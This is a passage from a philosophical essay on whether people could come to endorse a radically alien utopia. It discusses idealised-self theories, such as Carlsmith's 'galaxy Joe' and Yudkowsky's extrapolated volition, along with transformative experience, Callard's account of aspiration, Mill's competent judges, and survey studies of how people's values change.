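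Yudkowsky's example of great distance is another Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of study to say what the code of a safe AI should look like. Different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those Freds as himself. Yet today's Fred would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. Likewise, people who cannot picture the best future may be able to rule out some terrible ones.

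Yudkowsky would let humans do very little extrapolation of one another's wishes, because they are bad at it and too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's deeper wishes. Yudkowsky would let an AI go further, though a distant self's "no" would count for more than its "yes". He would let people's medium-distance selves decide whether to trust their long-distance wishes. He could accept handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, he writes, "but I would want there to be a comprehensible reason".

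Under this arrangement, people now need to understand only why the medium-distance selves are worth trusting, not the final wish itself. But the medium-distance selves would then have to judge minds that they could not fully understand either.

### Galaxy Joe

Many versions of the formula require the idealised self to have full information, and philosophers often write as if an ordinary person could have it after some extra reading. Carlsmith (2021) thinks that a being who really knew that much would be more like a god. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him "galaxy Joe".

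Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world. Light bounces in enormously complicated patterns between microscopic machines that look like mirrors and seem to flow in some strange way. Joe has no concept of what the machines are computing, or of the format they are computing it in. Galaxy Joe admits that he cannot explain the appeal, though he says warily that it is a little like happiness and mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe thinks the closest short answer is no.

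Now suppose that Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies and leans towards them. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously bad mistake. Joe knows that he would agree if he were enlarged in the same way. He still has to decide whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious that he cannot see, or has become an alien whose opinions matter to him no more than a paperclip maximiser's.

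If becoming galaxy Joe is the right idealisation, the formula implies that the machines are better for Joe than the puppies. But Joe doubts whether it is the right one, and he has no obvious way to check. A realist thinks there is a fact about the machines' value, which galaxy Joe either knows or does not, but a subjectivist cannot appeal to such a fact. Nor can Joe check that his values stayed the same while his mind grew. An engineer might check this for a paperclip maximiser by finding the part of the program that contains its goal, but Carlsmith points out that people have no such part. Their values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits of thought, and the idealisation was supposed to sort out what those values were.

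He also imagines an owner deciding whether to put down a dog called Fido, and asks if the owner should consult a galaxy-sized mind that had grown from Fido's. It seems odd to think that this mind's preferences would reveal what Fido really values. Unlike dogs, people can wish to understand more, which gives them some reason to listen to a self who does. But a person can want galaxy Joe's knowledge without wanting to share his preferences.

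Rosati's 1995 objection applies especially to approval by a better-informed self. As Norlin (1995) put it in a review of her article, somebody who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie just because "some imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to". Noggle similarly holds, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own.

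Railton avoids part of this problem by asking what the idealised self would want the actual self to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) illustrates the benefit with a labourer who never learned mathematics. His idealised self may long to work on a difficult problem, but can see that this would be a poor way for the labourer to spend his evening. Railton's approach helps more with how Joe should live than with what kind of world he should create, because galaxy Joe can admit that Joe would get nothing out of the machines and still urge him to build them.

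Shemmer also asks what would make the idealised self give good advice. He requires that somebody whom the actual person has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see why the advice makes sense. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory is trying to define. Galaxy Joe might meet Shemmer's condition through a series of intermediaries, with someone slightly wiser than Joe vouching for someone wiser still, and so on. However, a small error at each stage could leave Joe trusting the wrong being. Shemmer concludes that even the best version of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

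### Whether one mind could compare every life

Galaxy Joe may also be impossible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that nobody could have the knowledge that the theory demands. The idealised self has to compare all the lives open to a person, which seems to require knowing what each is like from the inside. In the forum post *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern breaks the argument into cases, which run roughly as follows:

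- If the judge only hears about a life, she may miss something that one can learn only by living it.
- If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. She cannot find out what it is like to be a monk who has never left his valley if she remembers ninety-nine other lives.
- If she forgets each life before starting the next, her judgements at different times may conflict, and it is unclear which of them should count.

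Rosati reached a similar conclusion by thinking about personality. According to Norlin, she contrasts choosing between two flavours of ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. The same person can taste both flavours, but fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could be both sorts would be so changeable that she might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

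How the judge learns the facts could also affect her verdict, a problem Velleman (1988) raised for Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Definition of Good*. The same facts may produce different desires depending on whether a person takes them in through words, pictures or metaphors. Someone who reads the figures on prison violence might react differently from someone who watches a film about it, and the requirement of "full information" does not specify which reaction to use.

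Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument assumes a judge who never errs, though a fallible judge might still be much better than we are. One reader of Gwern's post imagines two people who each live for a single day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody has to live both lives to see whose is better. Another reader suggests that if well-informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, perhaps neither life is better.

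These replies work for easy comparisons, but comparing an alien utopia with our own world is about as hard as a comparison can be. Norlin suggests that the idealised self could know only what the person is capable of knowing. That adviser is much easier to believe in, and Joe could probably trust her. But if no human being could grasp what is good about the flowing machines, neither could she, and she would have no basis for recommending them. Advocates of an alien utopia therefore need an adviser who can understand more than any human could, and that is the adviser Joe has most reason to doubt.

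### Why a subjectivist would idealise

A person who thinks that attitudes create value may have no reason to consult idealised attitudes. David Enoch made this objection in 2005, and Sobel explains it with Enoch's example of a watch. People replace a flat battery because they want the watch to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a flat battery. Likewise, if a person's attitudes make things good, it is hard to see what is wrong with the attitudes they already have. Subjectivists can reply that idealised attitudes fit our convictions better, since nobody wants to say that drinking poison by mistake is good for people. Enoch thinks that a theory needs more support than this, and that without it the idealisation looks like something added only to get the right answers.

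Sobel answers that idealisation has a straightforward purpose, which is to let people respond to what an option is really like. Suppose a company wants to know which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. It might have her rinse her mouth between spoonfuls and vary the order of the flavours, so that the taste of toothpaste does not spoil the first one. The company wants her to respond to the ice cream itself, and does not assume that there is a correct favourite apart from what she likes. Similarly, whether a lemon is yellow may depend on how it looks to people, but we still judge its colour in daylight rather than under a red lamp.

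Enoch was not convinced, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. According to Sobel, Enoch had already conceded that his argument does not apply to subjectivists who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel's answer does seem enough to justify some idealisation, since a person who wants the diamond has an obvious reason to care which box it is in.

It is less clear that the answer justifies consulting galaxy Joe. The company rinses the taster's mouth without changing which flavours she enjoys. Joe's opinion is the kind that Sobel wants to count if he loves the machines because he finally knows what they are like, but not if he loves them because the enlargement gave him new tastes. The two explanations may be impossible to separate, because Joe might be unable to learn what the machines are like without acquiring the sort of mind that loves them.

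### When the order of reflection matters

Even if everyone agreed on how much an idealised self should know, the order in which someone learned it could affect what they came to value. Philosophers call this path dependence, and Carlsmith notes that it often happens in real life. A man meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, starts reading Seneca and makes friends with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have read the same books years later and thought little of them.

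A simple model shows how reflection can reach a stable answer that is not the only one it could have reached. Someone draws a ball at random from a bag containing one red ball and one blue ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After thousands of draws, the proportion of red balls barely changes, but at the start it was equally likely to settle anywhere between nearly none and nearly all. If people's early conclusions make them more receptive to similar conclusions later, their values could become just as stable and depend just as much on chance. The fact that more thought no longer changes someone's mind would then be poor evidence that they had found out what they valued all along.

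Almost all of the possible idealised selves could approve of how they came about, so their approval is little help in choosing among them. Carlsmith points out that somebody brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably regard the brainwashing as enlightenment, since it led him to make paperclips. Galaxy Joe's confidence in his own enlargement counts for no more than this unless there is some other reason to favour the enlargement.

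Joe could let his present opinions decide how to idealise him, but those opinions may conflict or be mistaken. He may want to be consistent and also want to keep convictions that contradict each other. Or he might prefer a form of reflection that protected his current beliefs from any new evidence. Most of us would say that he would not want this if he thought about it more, but that reply appeals to another idealised self, and we need a method for choosing that one.

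Yudkowsky tries to avoid the circularity by working in stages. People first ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then use the answer in the next round. They can start there because they know roughly what it is to know more before they have a theory of wisdom. An invented quality such as being "flongy", by contrast, cannot be defined by asking how people would define it if they were flongier. The method is still path-dependent, because somebody has to decide what to learn first.

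There is also no obvious point at which to stop improving the imagined self. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step. He can always ask why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another set of checkers, and he compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has the final word. Idealised selves are possible advisers, and a person has to choose which to listen to. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to reject such a self. Where the advisers mostly agree, their agreement can still guide a person. Hardly any version of Carlsmith who had thought carefully would want to devote everything to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him, even if his idealised selves disagreed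 about the best use of a galaxy. Yudkowsky likewise says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match humanity's extrapolated volition, and that people should work out their own philosophies.

If Carlsmith is right, an alien utopia does not become good for Joe merely because an idealised version of him would approve of it. That approval is then advice, and how much weight it deserves depends on how the idealised version came about and whether other careful versions of him would agree.

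### Whether people would agree after reflection

The claim that humanity would endorse a utopia on reflection assumes that different people would reach similar conclusions. Yudkowsky hopes for enough agreement to act on, though he doubts that everyone would accept a single moral theory. He guesses that the more obviously people need something, the more likely their medium-distance wishes are to coincide. He also considers what would happen if only 20% of people cared about kindness, even after extrapolation. The rest, who would lose nothing by it, might let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He still refuses to write a list of fixed rights into the procedure, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten wrong.

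Tomasik (2017) doubts that the disagreements would be minor. Yudkowsky had suggested that people might all want to avoid being eaten by paperclip maximisers and differ only about matters like pizza toppings, which the AI could leave to them. Tomasik replies that many human values conflict directly. For example, people disagree about whether allowing or removing the freedom to do evil would make a world a dystopia. Nature lovers might want to simulate predators killing prey, which people who care about animal suffering would want to stop. Abundance would not end such disputes, because many people have preferences about what happens in the whole world, not only in their own lives. Tomasik expects that any compromise would mostly reflect who held power when advanced AI arrived. He grants Yudkowsky that an imperfect agreement could still help people a great deal, but questions whether the result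 would deserve to be called a utopia.

In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that whether people agree now is a poor guide to whether they would agree after reflection. Almost everybody wants better health, but often as a means to other things. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfied preferences can support the same hospital. With much more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss that left people with hardly any preferences to satisfy, which the second would consider a waste.

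People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation forbidding the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Agreement of this kind might disappear if people could reflect without such pressure.

Nobody has reflected for very long. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people who reflect to walkers who set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees will be less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws them back together. A realist may think that the truth would, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that convergence is more likely if realism is correct. But they expect the true morality to strike most people as weird or even alien. People might avoid learning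 it if moral beliefs motivate them, or learn it and carry on as before if such beliefs don't.

If realism is false, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for people to arrive at the same view. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. To converge, people would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far to depart from their starting views. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that subjectivists can hardly appeal to one objectively correct way to idealise everybody, since suspicion of objective correctness is what makes people subjectivists.

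People may also not want to do what their idealised selves recommend. The authors imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to put their partner's interests above a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. The authors suspect that many people would regard their idealised selves much as Joe regards galaxy Joe.

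These arguments are weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal than against the hope for a shared utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the possible value, and they think small disagreements can lose nearly all of it. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where people's wishes cohere, and he wants it to settle a few background rules and leave people to run their own lives. People who disagreed about galaxy Joe's machines could still agree that nobody should have to age and die. They would recognise the good in that today, so such agreement is little evidence that humanity would come to endorse a world it now finds alien.

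## How people come to value what they could not value before

Consulting an idealised self does not change the actual person. Joe could take galaxy Joe's advice and build the flowing machines, but he would still see no value in them. People might instead come to value a strange future by changing gradually, with each stage making the next one intelligible. By the end they would actually approve of that future, and they could explain how they came to do so.

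Most people find kissing revolting at eight but not as adults. Puberty causes much of that change in values whatever the child thinks about it, and a drug might make Joe love the machines in the same way. Gradual growth can reconcile the two beliefs about utopia only if people have some reason to take each step before they can fully appreciate where it leads, and it is not obvious that they could have one.

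### Choosing what one cannot yet judge

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless, the change is permanent, and modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends have converted and say they would never go back. When you ask what it is like, they answer that a mere human could not understand.

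According to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, you should choose the option with the highest expected value. To calculate an option's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. You cannot do this for the vampire's offer, because you cannot assign a value to a life you are unable to imagine.

Paul finds the same gap in a much smaller choice. Someone at breakfast in Thailand can have pineapple, which she likes, or durian, which she has never tried. Some people have compared eating durian to eating vanilla ice cream beside a sewer, and others call it the king of fruits. She can't learn from either description how it will taste to her, so although she can give pineapple a value, say 6, she has no value to give durian.

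Someone who has never tasted durian could estimate its value to her from other people's ratings. If seven in ten newcomers rated it 9 and the rest rated it 0, its expected value would be 6.3, and she should try it. Paul accepts that people can decide this way, but finds the method unsatisfying for life-changing decisions because it ignores what the new life would be like for the particular person living it.

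Statistics help even less when an experience changes what a person cares about. Suppose you rate human life 8 and a vampire's life 3, but after being bitten you would rate human life 2 and a vampire's life 9. You want to stay human now, though you would be glad to be a vampire once you were one. The enthusiasm of friends who have become vampires doesn't settle whether you should join them, since they now have vampires' preferences. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that such a choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases", and that any answer would arbitrarily favour one of them.

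Paul believes that many real decisions have this structure, such as having a first child or getting a cochlear implant after building a life in the Deaf community. She concludes that people should base such choices on whether they want to discover who they will become.

A curious person could accept a strange future for the sake of discovery. Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, objects that this reason would support having a child and emigrating equally well. It would also support entering a horrible society, if its horrors were new. Someone who chooses a future for this reason has agreed to try it but has not yet endorsed it.

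Paul's problem is most severe when a person must decide everything at once. A vampire's bite takes a second, but few good futures would arrive overnight. Somebody who approached one slowly could learn about it along the way, though they would still need a reason to start.

### Reasons that start from present motives

Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote about moral catastrophe) had a strict view of what could count as such a reason. His view, a form of internalism, was that a person's reasons for action depend on their motivations. *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (Queloz, 2024) contains a formula from his later work, which says that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from their existing motives. Those motives include emotional habits, loyalties, projects and ways of evaluating things, as well as desires, and they need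 not be selfish.

The route has to be sound because people make mistakes. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. He would mix it with tonic, but he has no reason to drink it, because his desire for a gin and tonic would not lead him to drink it if he knew it was petrol.

Deliberation can correct errors of fact, but it can also lead people to new desires. According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, Williams thought that imagination guides deliberation, rather than rules, so it can be unclear what a person has reason to do. For example, a woman might love gossip but never have considered reading a novel. A friend tells her that novels are gossip about people who don't exist. Once she pictures reading one in that way, her love of gossip may make her want to.

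After a few years of novels, she might notice that she enjoys some sentences more than the plots, and this might lead her to poetry that has no plot. There was a sound route from gossip to novels, and another from her new love of sentences to the poems. But there need not have been one from gossip to the poems when she started, because she did not yet have the motive for the second step. A series of steps, each reasonable to the person who takes it, can therefore lead someone to a place she had no reason to go at the beginning.

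Gradual growth differs from consulting an idealised self because it could take people to a future they would now find alien without anyone acting against their own motives. This also makes it hard to assess, because on Williams's view, people now may have no reason to want that future, only a reason to take the first step.

Williams allowed that people can extend someone's motives by talking to him. Suppose a man feels nothing for his servants, and a friend tells him that he has a reason to treat them with respect. If internalism is correct, her claim is false when she makes it. But he may begin to care about them because he wants her to think well of him, and her claim then becomes true. Queloz, drawing on work by Miranda Fricker, calls such claims proleptic, meaning that they anticipate something that is not yet the case. The friend's remark changes the man's motives because he already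 wants her respect, and it would do so just as well if she were recommending cruelty.

### A student of music

Callard borrows the word "proleptic" for a different purpose. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people can work towards a value because of that value, though they don't yet fully hold it. She distinguishes this from "self-cultivation", her term for changing oneself to serve values one already has.

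Her own life provided an example of each. When she visited relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing food because she was a vegetarian. She decided that a good guest would eat and even enjoy what was served, so she taught herself to like meat. That was self-cultivation, because she valued hospitality throughout and knew what she would gain. But when she began a doctorate in classics, the only gain she could have named was "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages and went to Rome to speak Latin before she began to see what was good about being a classicist. She felt grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and then felt a duty to keep the texts alive for others.

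The main example in the book is a student who takes a class in music appreciation. Reviewers of the book describe her progress in enough detail to follow it:

1. She doesn't care much for classical music, but she has caught glimpses of something in it and is dissatisfied with her own indifference.
2. She enrols. As Hartman's review of *Aspiration* points out, decision theory counts this as a mistake, because a psychology course would satisfy her present desires better.
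3. She has to make herself listen. She promises herself chocolate if she lasts until the end of a symphony, or daydreams about walking into a concert hall as someone who loves music.
4. She wants a good grade, like her classmate, who cares about nothing else. If somebody offered them both a way to get top marks without coming to appreciate music, he would take it and she would refuse.
5. If all goes well, she starts to hear more in the music and no longer needs the chocolate. She can now say what she was looking for.

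Callard asks what reason a student has for listening to music she is still learning to love. If the student says that music is valuable in itself, she is pretending to love it more than she does. If she says that she wants a good grade, she sounds like a classmate who cares only about the grade. Callard answers that the student has one reason with two faces, which she calls a proleptic reason. The nearer face is what appeals to the student now, such as the grade or a chocolate reward. The farther face is the value of music, which only the person she is trying to become will see clearly.

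In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Agnes Callard argues that a proleptic reason is not internal in Bernard Williams's sense, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. It also avoids the fault she finds in Paul's proposal, because the music student wants music, and an equally surprising experience of something else would not do.

Callard also has to answer a dilemma about creating one's own values. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, it isn't really new, but if it doesn't follow from them, she has acquired it by accident. Hartman thinks Callard is right to reject this choice, because a person can start with a poor grasp of a value and improve that grasp by her own efforts. The value can then be new to her without having arrived by chance.

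People could aspire to a strange future in the same way if they had glimpsed some of what was good about it. The best moments of their lives, which Carlsmith and Bostrom take as hints of what life could be like, might provide that glimpse. Callard's account does not explain how people could aspire to a future they have not glimpsed at all. Joe has no inkling of what is good about the flowing machines, so he would have to start with something closer to what he knows.

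### Whether aspiring needs a special kind of reason

The philosopher Paul Katsafanas agrees that people work to acquire new values but doubts that they need proleptic reasons to do it. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, describes how he learned to love running. At first he wanted to stop at every moment of a run, but he kept at it because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. Running became easier, and he noticed pleasures he hadn't expected, such as keeping himself on course despite fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every point, and he gained more of them as he went on.

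Katsafanas also thinks Callard makes too much of the student's ignorance. People rarely understand their goals completely. Someone arguing with a friend may not realise that jealousy is driving him, but he is still arguing intentionally and for reasons. The student can say that music seems valuable to her, or that people she respects love it and she wants to know why. Katsafanas thinks either is a perfectly good reason to listen.

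Callard had already answered a similar objection in her 2017 essay. She expected critics to say that the student's slight liking for music explains her progress, just as hospitality explained eating meat. She replied that an aspirant's early appreciation is like "the spongy mud of a swamp" underfoot, while a self-cultivator has firm ground from the start.

Callard admits that a stubborn critic would not accept a metaphor, so she turns to university education. She concludes that students direct their own learning without yet knowing its value. They differ from well-informed shoppers, who know what they want before they arrive, because they come partly to learn what is worth wanting. They also differ from small children, whose teachers understand the point of their education on their behalf, and it would be insulting to treat adults that way.

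This is a good argument that people can take part in acquiring new values. It does less to show that they need a special kind of reason, because Katsafanas's runner also fits neither model. Neither he nor anyone else knew in advance what he would come to enjoy. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, criticises Callard from the opposite direction. If the student already partly grasps music, her partial liking can draw her on, as a lover is drawn to someone he doesn't yet know well. Wolfson thinks Callard stresses the student's ignorance so heavily that the student never seems to want to listen to any music.

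Callard and her critics agree that a person can have reasons to become someone with different values, so their dispute matters little to the question about utopia. If Katsafanas is right, such growth is less mysterious than Callard supposes, and people could come to love a strange future through a series of ordinary reasons.

### Aspiring without a model

Katsafanas observes in passing that all of Callard's aspirants are trying to acquire values that other people already have. A music student can watch the audience at a concert, and a teacher can tell her what to listen for. Callard stresses that aspirants need mentors because their grasp of the value is weak. This is troubling for utopia because nobody has lived in the best possible future, so nobody can mentor those who want to reach it.

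People might learn to value new things from mentors who are only slightly ahead of them. The first person to learn a new art would have no teacher but could teach a second, and presumably a few pioneers began every human practice this way. This works only if the steps are small enough for the pioneers to take without guidance.

A student who is still learning to value something also has trouble telling whether she is making progress. Thomason (2019), in a review of *Aspiration*, agrees with Callard that trying to like something is different from pretending to like it, but doubts that people can easily tell which they are doing. In her example, someone trying to like yoga may be unsure whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends may be unsure too, particularly as she is under pressure to be the sort of person who prefers kale to doughnuts. In a society that everyone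 praised as a utopia, the pressure to feel at home would be far greater.

Thomason adds that people often change without aspiring to. Someone who gets up early because she has no other time to exercise may discover months later that she has become a morning person. She can explain what is good about mornings, but she never set out to appreciate them. Much of the growth that leads to a better future could happen this way. Her change would still be growth if she had good reasons for liking mornings, although she couldn't claim to have changed for those reasons.

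Callard's account also offers no independent test of whether a change is for the better. In the 2017 essay she assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements. In the book she says nobody can aspire to be a gangster, because a gangster's life contains no real value to aspire to, only things like money and power. Thomason finds this too moralistic, and asks whether the heavy-metal group Motörhead could have aspired to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, as their singer promised. If Callard is right about gangsters, people cannot use the fact that they are aspiring as evidence that their goal is good, because they would have to know it was good before they could say they were aspiring and not merely ambitious.

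### Judges who have tried both

People who have completed a change may be better placed to judge whether it was an improvement. John Stuart Mill built a test on this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861). One pleasure is more desirable than another if nearly everyone who has experienced both clearly prefers it, and not out of a sense of duty. He thought such people would choose a life that used their higher faculties even if it brought more discontent. He argued that if a fool or a pig disagreed, it was because they knew only their own side of the question.

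By this test, the student at the end of her course can judge both pop songs and string quartets, while her classmate can judge only the songs. To learn about a strange society, we would consult people who had lived both in it and in ours.

Experience of something new can make a person less able to enjoy what she liked before. Suppose that a pop song gave a student pleasure worth 8 when she was fifteen. She now notices that it uses the same four chords throughout, and it gives her only 3, while a quartet gives her 7. She has experienced both and sincerely prefers the quartet. But if these numbers measure what she enjoyed, the song gave her more pleasure at fifteen than the quartet does now. Her preference shows that she should listen to quartets now, but it doesn't settle whether she gained by learning to enjoy them.

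Mill partly foresaw this. His judges had to be equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both pleasures, which would rule out the student. When critics pointed out that many who love poetry in their youth later become lazy and selfish, he answered that the capacity for nobler feelings is a tender plant that dies easily without care. He did not allow for people losing the capacity for simple pleasures, which education may destroy just as thoroughly.

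Applied strictly, Mill's condition that judges be able to enjoy both of the things they compare leaves few judges where people most need them. Many adults can still enjoy both novels and gossip, but perhaps nobody could still enjoy human life as humans do after a century with a far larger mind. Part of Agar's worry about radical enhancement was that such people would find their earlier lives boring. A judge who can't return to the old way of life may also praise the new one because it is the only one available, which is the problem of adaptive preferences.

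The test is easier to apply when people change gradually. A student one term into her course can probably still enjoy the songs she liked in the summer, so she can compare them fairly with what she enjoys now. A student two terms in can do the same for the term before. Each comparison has a competent judge, but none of these judges has compared the beginning with the end, and losses too small to notice at each stage could add up to a large one over a hundred stages.

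### Reaching a strange world in small steps

Bostrom relies on something like this in his essay "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008). He calls a being posthuman if at least one of its capacities for healthy life, thinking or emotion far exceeds what any present human could attain without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be extremely worthwhile, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people.

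To make this plausible, he tells a story in which the reader gradually improves. At first you feel stronger, and a minor knee problem goes away. You concentrate more easily, remember names when you need them, and become better company. You hear layers of structure in music that you used to miss. The gossip magazines you used to read still amuse you, but you now get more out of Proust. By your 170th birthday, you listen to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music, and you talk to your friends in a language that grew out of English and expresses thoughts no unenhanced human could have. You also play a new kind of game that is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years.

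Almost anyone would welcome the cured knee, and Bostrom's story moves from there to the game in gradual steps. In Callard's terms, the early improvements are self-cultivation, because people already want health and a good memory. Later you come to love art forms that did not exist when you began, so you must have learned to value them. Bostrom lets you keep your old pleasures for a while so that you can compare them with the new ones, as Mill wanted.

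He also considers whether you would still be the same person after such a change. Children become adults with very different minds, and most people think the children survive this and benefit from it. A slow change that preserves memories and many existing abilities seems less likely to destroy a person than a sudden one.

The story shows that a person could move from familiar goods to very strange ones without ever wanting to turn back. It cannot show that this would happen, because Bostrom narrates it and decides that you enjoy each stage. He could as easily have written that at 120 you found your friends' conversation unbearably slow. His descriptions also become less specific as the story goes on. He can say exactly what is good about a healthy knee, but he can say little more about the game than that it is wonderful.

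Karnofsky also uses small steps in Cold Takes. Between his most cautious and most radical utopias, he describes one in which nobody has to work for food or medicine and people devote themselves to ambitious art, games and science. In one of its artworks, the audience lives through a simulation of the first fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly and painfully fails. Soon after the divorce, the character walks into a bar and hears a band playing exactly the right song. The simulation then ends, and critics review the whole experience as a "song".

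This would bewilder someone from 1800, but anyone who has been moved by a song can see its appeal. People in this world still have careers, rivalries and heartbreak. In Karnofsky's next version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and less jealous. He admits that this version already feels a little duller and more alien.

He then suggests letting people try several worlds. Each person starts in a waiting room with four doors, one for each of his utopias, and chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. They might keep a password that takes them back at any time, or forget the waiting room and return automatically after ten years. They live long enough to spend about two periods of sixty or seventy years behind each door. Somebody who had been through two doors and still remembered both would be close to one of Mill's competent judges. But a person in the waiting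 room for the first time has not tried any of the worlds, just as the diner has never tasted durian.

Karnofsky expects people to improve the world through many separate decisions, some of which they will regret and reverse, rather than to design the real future like this. Much about the present would horrify a person from 300 years ago, but he suggests that someone who lived through all 300 years one step at a time "might feel okay about it". Sexual customs have moved some way towards those of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a dystopia of casual sex and shallow pleasure. But people who want to be monogamous still can be, and he considers the changes more good than bad. He therefore thinks people are entitled to resist a radically different world before they have been through the steps that lead to it.

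His remark about the 300 years is a guess about a hypothetical person, since no one has lived even half that long. Franklin died in 1790, so he did not gradually come to accept the twenty-first century, and the people who live in it were born long after him.

### Whether adults change or generations do

A society's values can change greatly without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of all adults are old and half are young, and 20% of the old and 60% of the young approve of some practice, so 40% approve overall. Thirty years later, the old have died, the young have become old without changing their views, and 90% of the new young adults approve. Overall approval has risen to 75%.

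A society could reach a utopia that its inhabitants endorse without anyone who was repelled by it changing their mind, if those people were gradually replaced by others who endorsed it. Researchers can study how far real societies change through this kind of replacement by asking the same people the same questions several times.

In "Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data" (2020), the sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey. Groups of adults in this large American survey were interviewed three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014.

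People often give a different answer on a different day, so counting those who changed their answers would have misled Kiley and Vaisey. Instead, they compared how well the first and second answers predicted the third. If a woman really changed her mind about the death penalty between the first and second interviews, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If her answers only vary around a fixed opinion, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

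The pattern varied between questions, but overall it fitted fixed opinions better. Most apparent changes of mind did not last. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, and somewhat more common on prominent public issues and public behaviour than on private attitudes. This suggests that much social change happens through new generations, as in the example.

Four years is a short time to look for growth, however. Katsafanas took a while to love running, and a person who changed slowly over thirty years might appear stable in every four-year window. Philipp Lersch addressed this problem in "Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course" (2023) with 428 measures from six much longer panel studies in five countries. He concluded that early experience has a strong influence, but that lasting change also occurs well into adulthood.

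Some values have changed far too quickly for generational replacement to explain. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from little more than a tenth of adults in 1988 to nearly half in 2010. Dawn Baunach (2012) separated the effect of new generations from that of people changing their views, and found that the latter accounted for most of the rise. Many living people have therefore got over the kind of disgust that an eighteenth-century visitor would feel at two men marrying.

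None of these studies can show whether the people who changed had grown. Someone may have come to accept same-sex marriage after getting to know a gay colleague's family, or may have noticed that disapproval had become embarrassing. Either way, they would give the same new answer in every later interview. Reasons can also play a part when attitudes change because one generation replaces another. Callard thinks it appropriate for parents and teachers to choose values for small children, but she expects people to take over that work by the time they reach university. A generation could examine the values it inherited and reject some of them for good reasons, even if its parents were never convinced.

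People alive today could want their descendants to go through such a process, even if they themselves stayed as they were. They would then be endorsing a way of growing up, not the society it led to.

### How well people judge change

People who say they would never come to love a strange future are making a prediction about themselves. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested such predictions in "The End of History Illusion" (2013), with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change over the next ten. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. For example, 40-year-olds remembered more change than 30-year-olds expected.

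In a smaller experiment with 170 people, the researchers asked some how much they would pay to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, and the answers averaged $129. They asked the others how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today, and the answers averaged $80.

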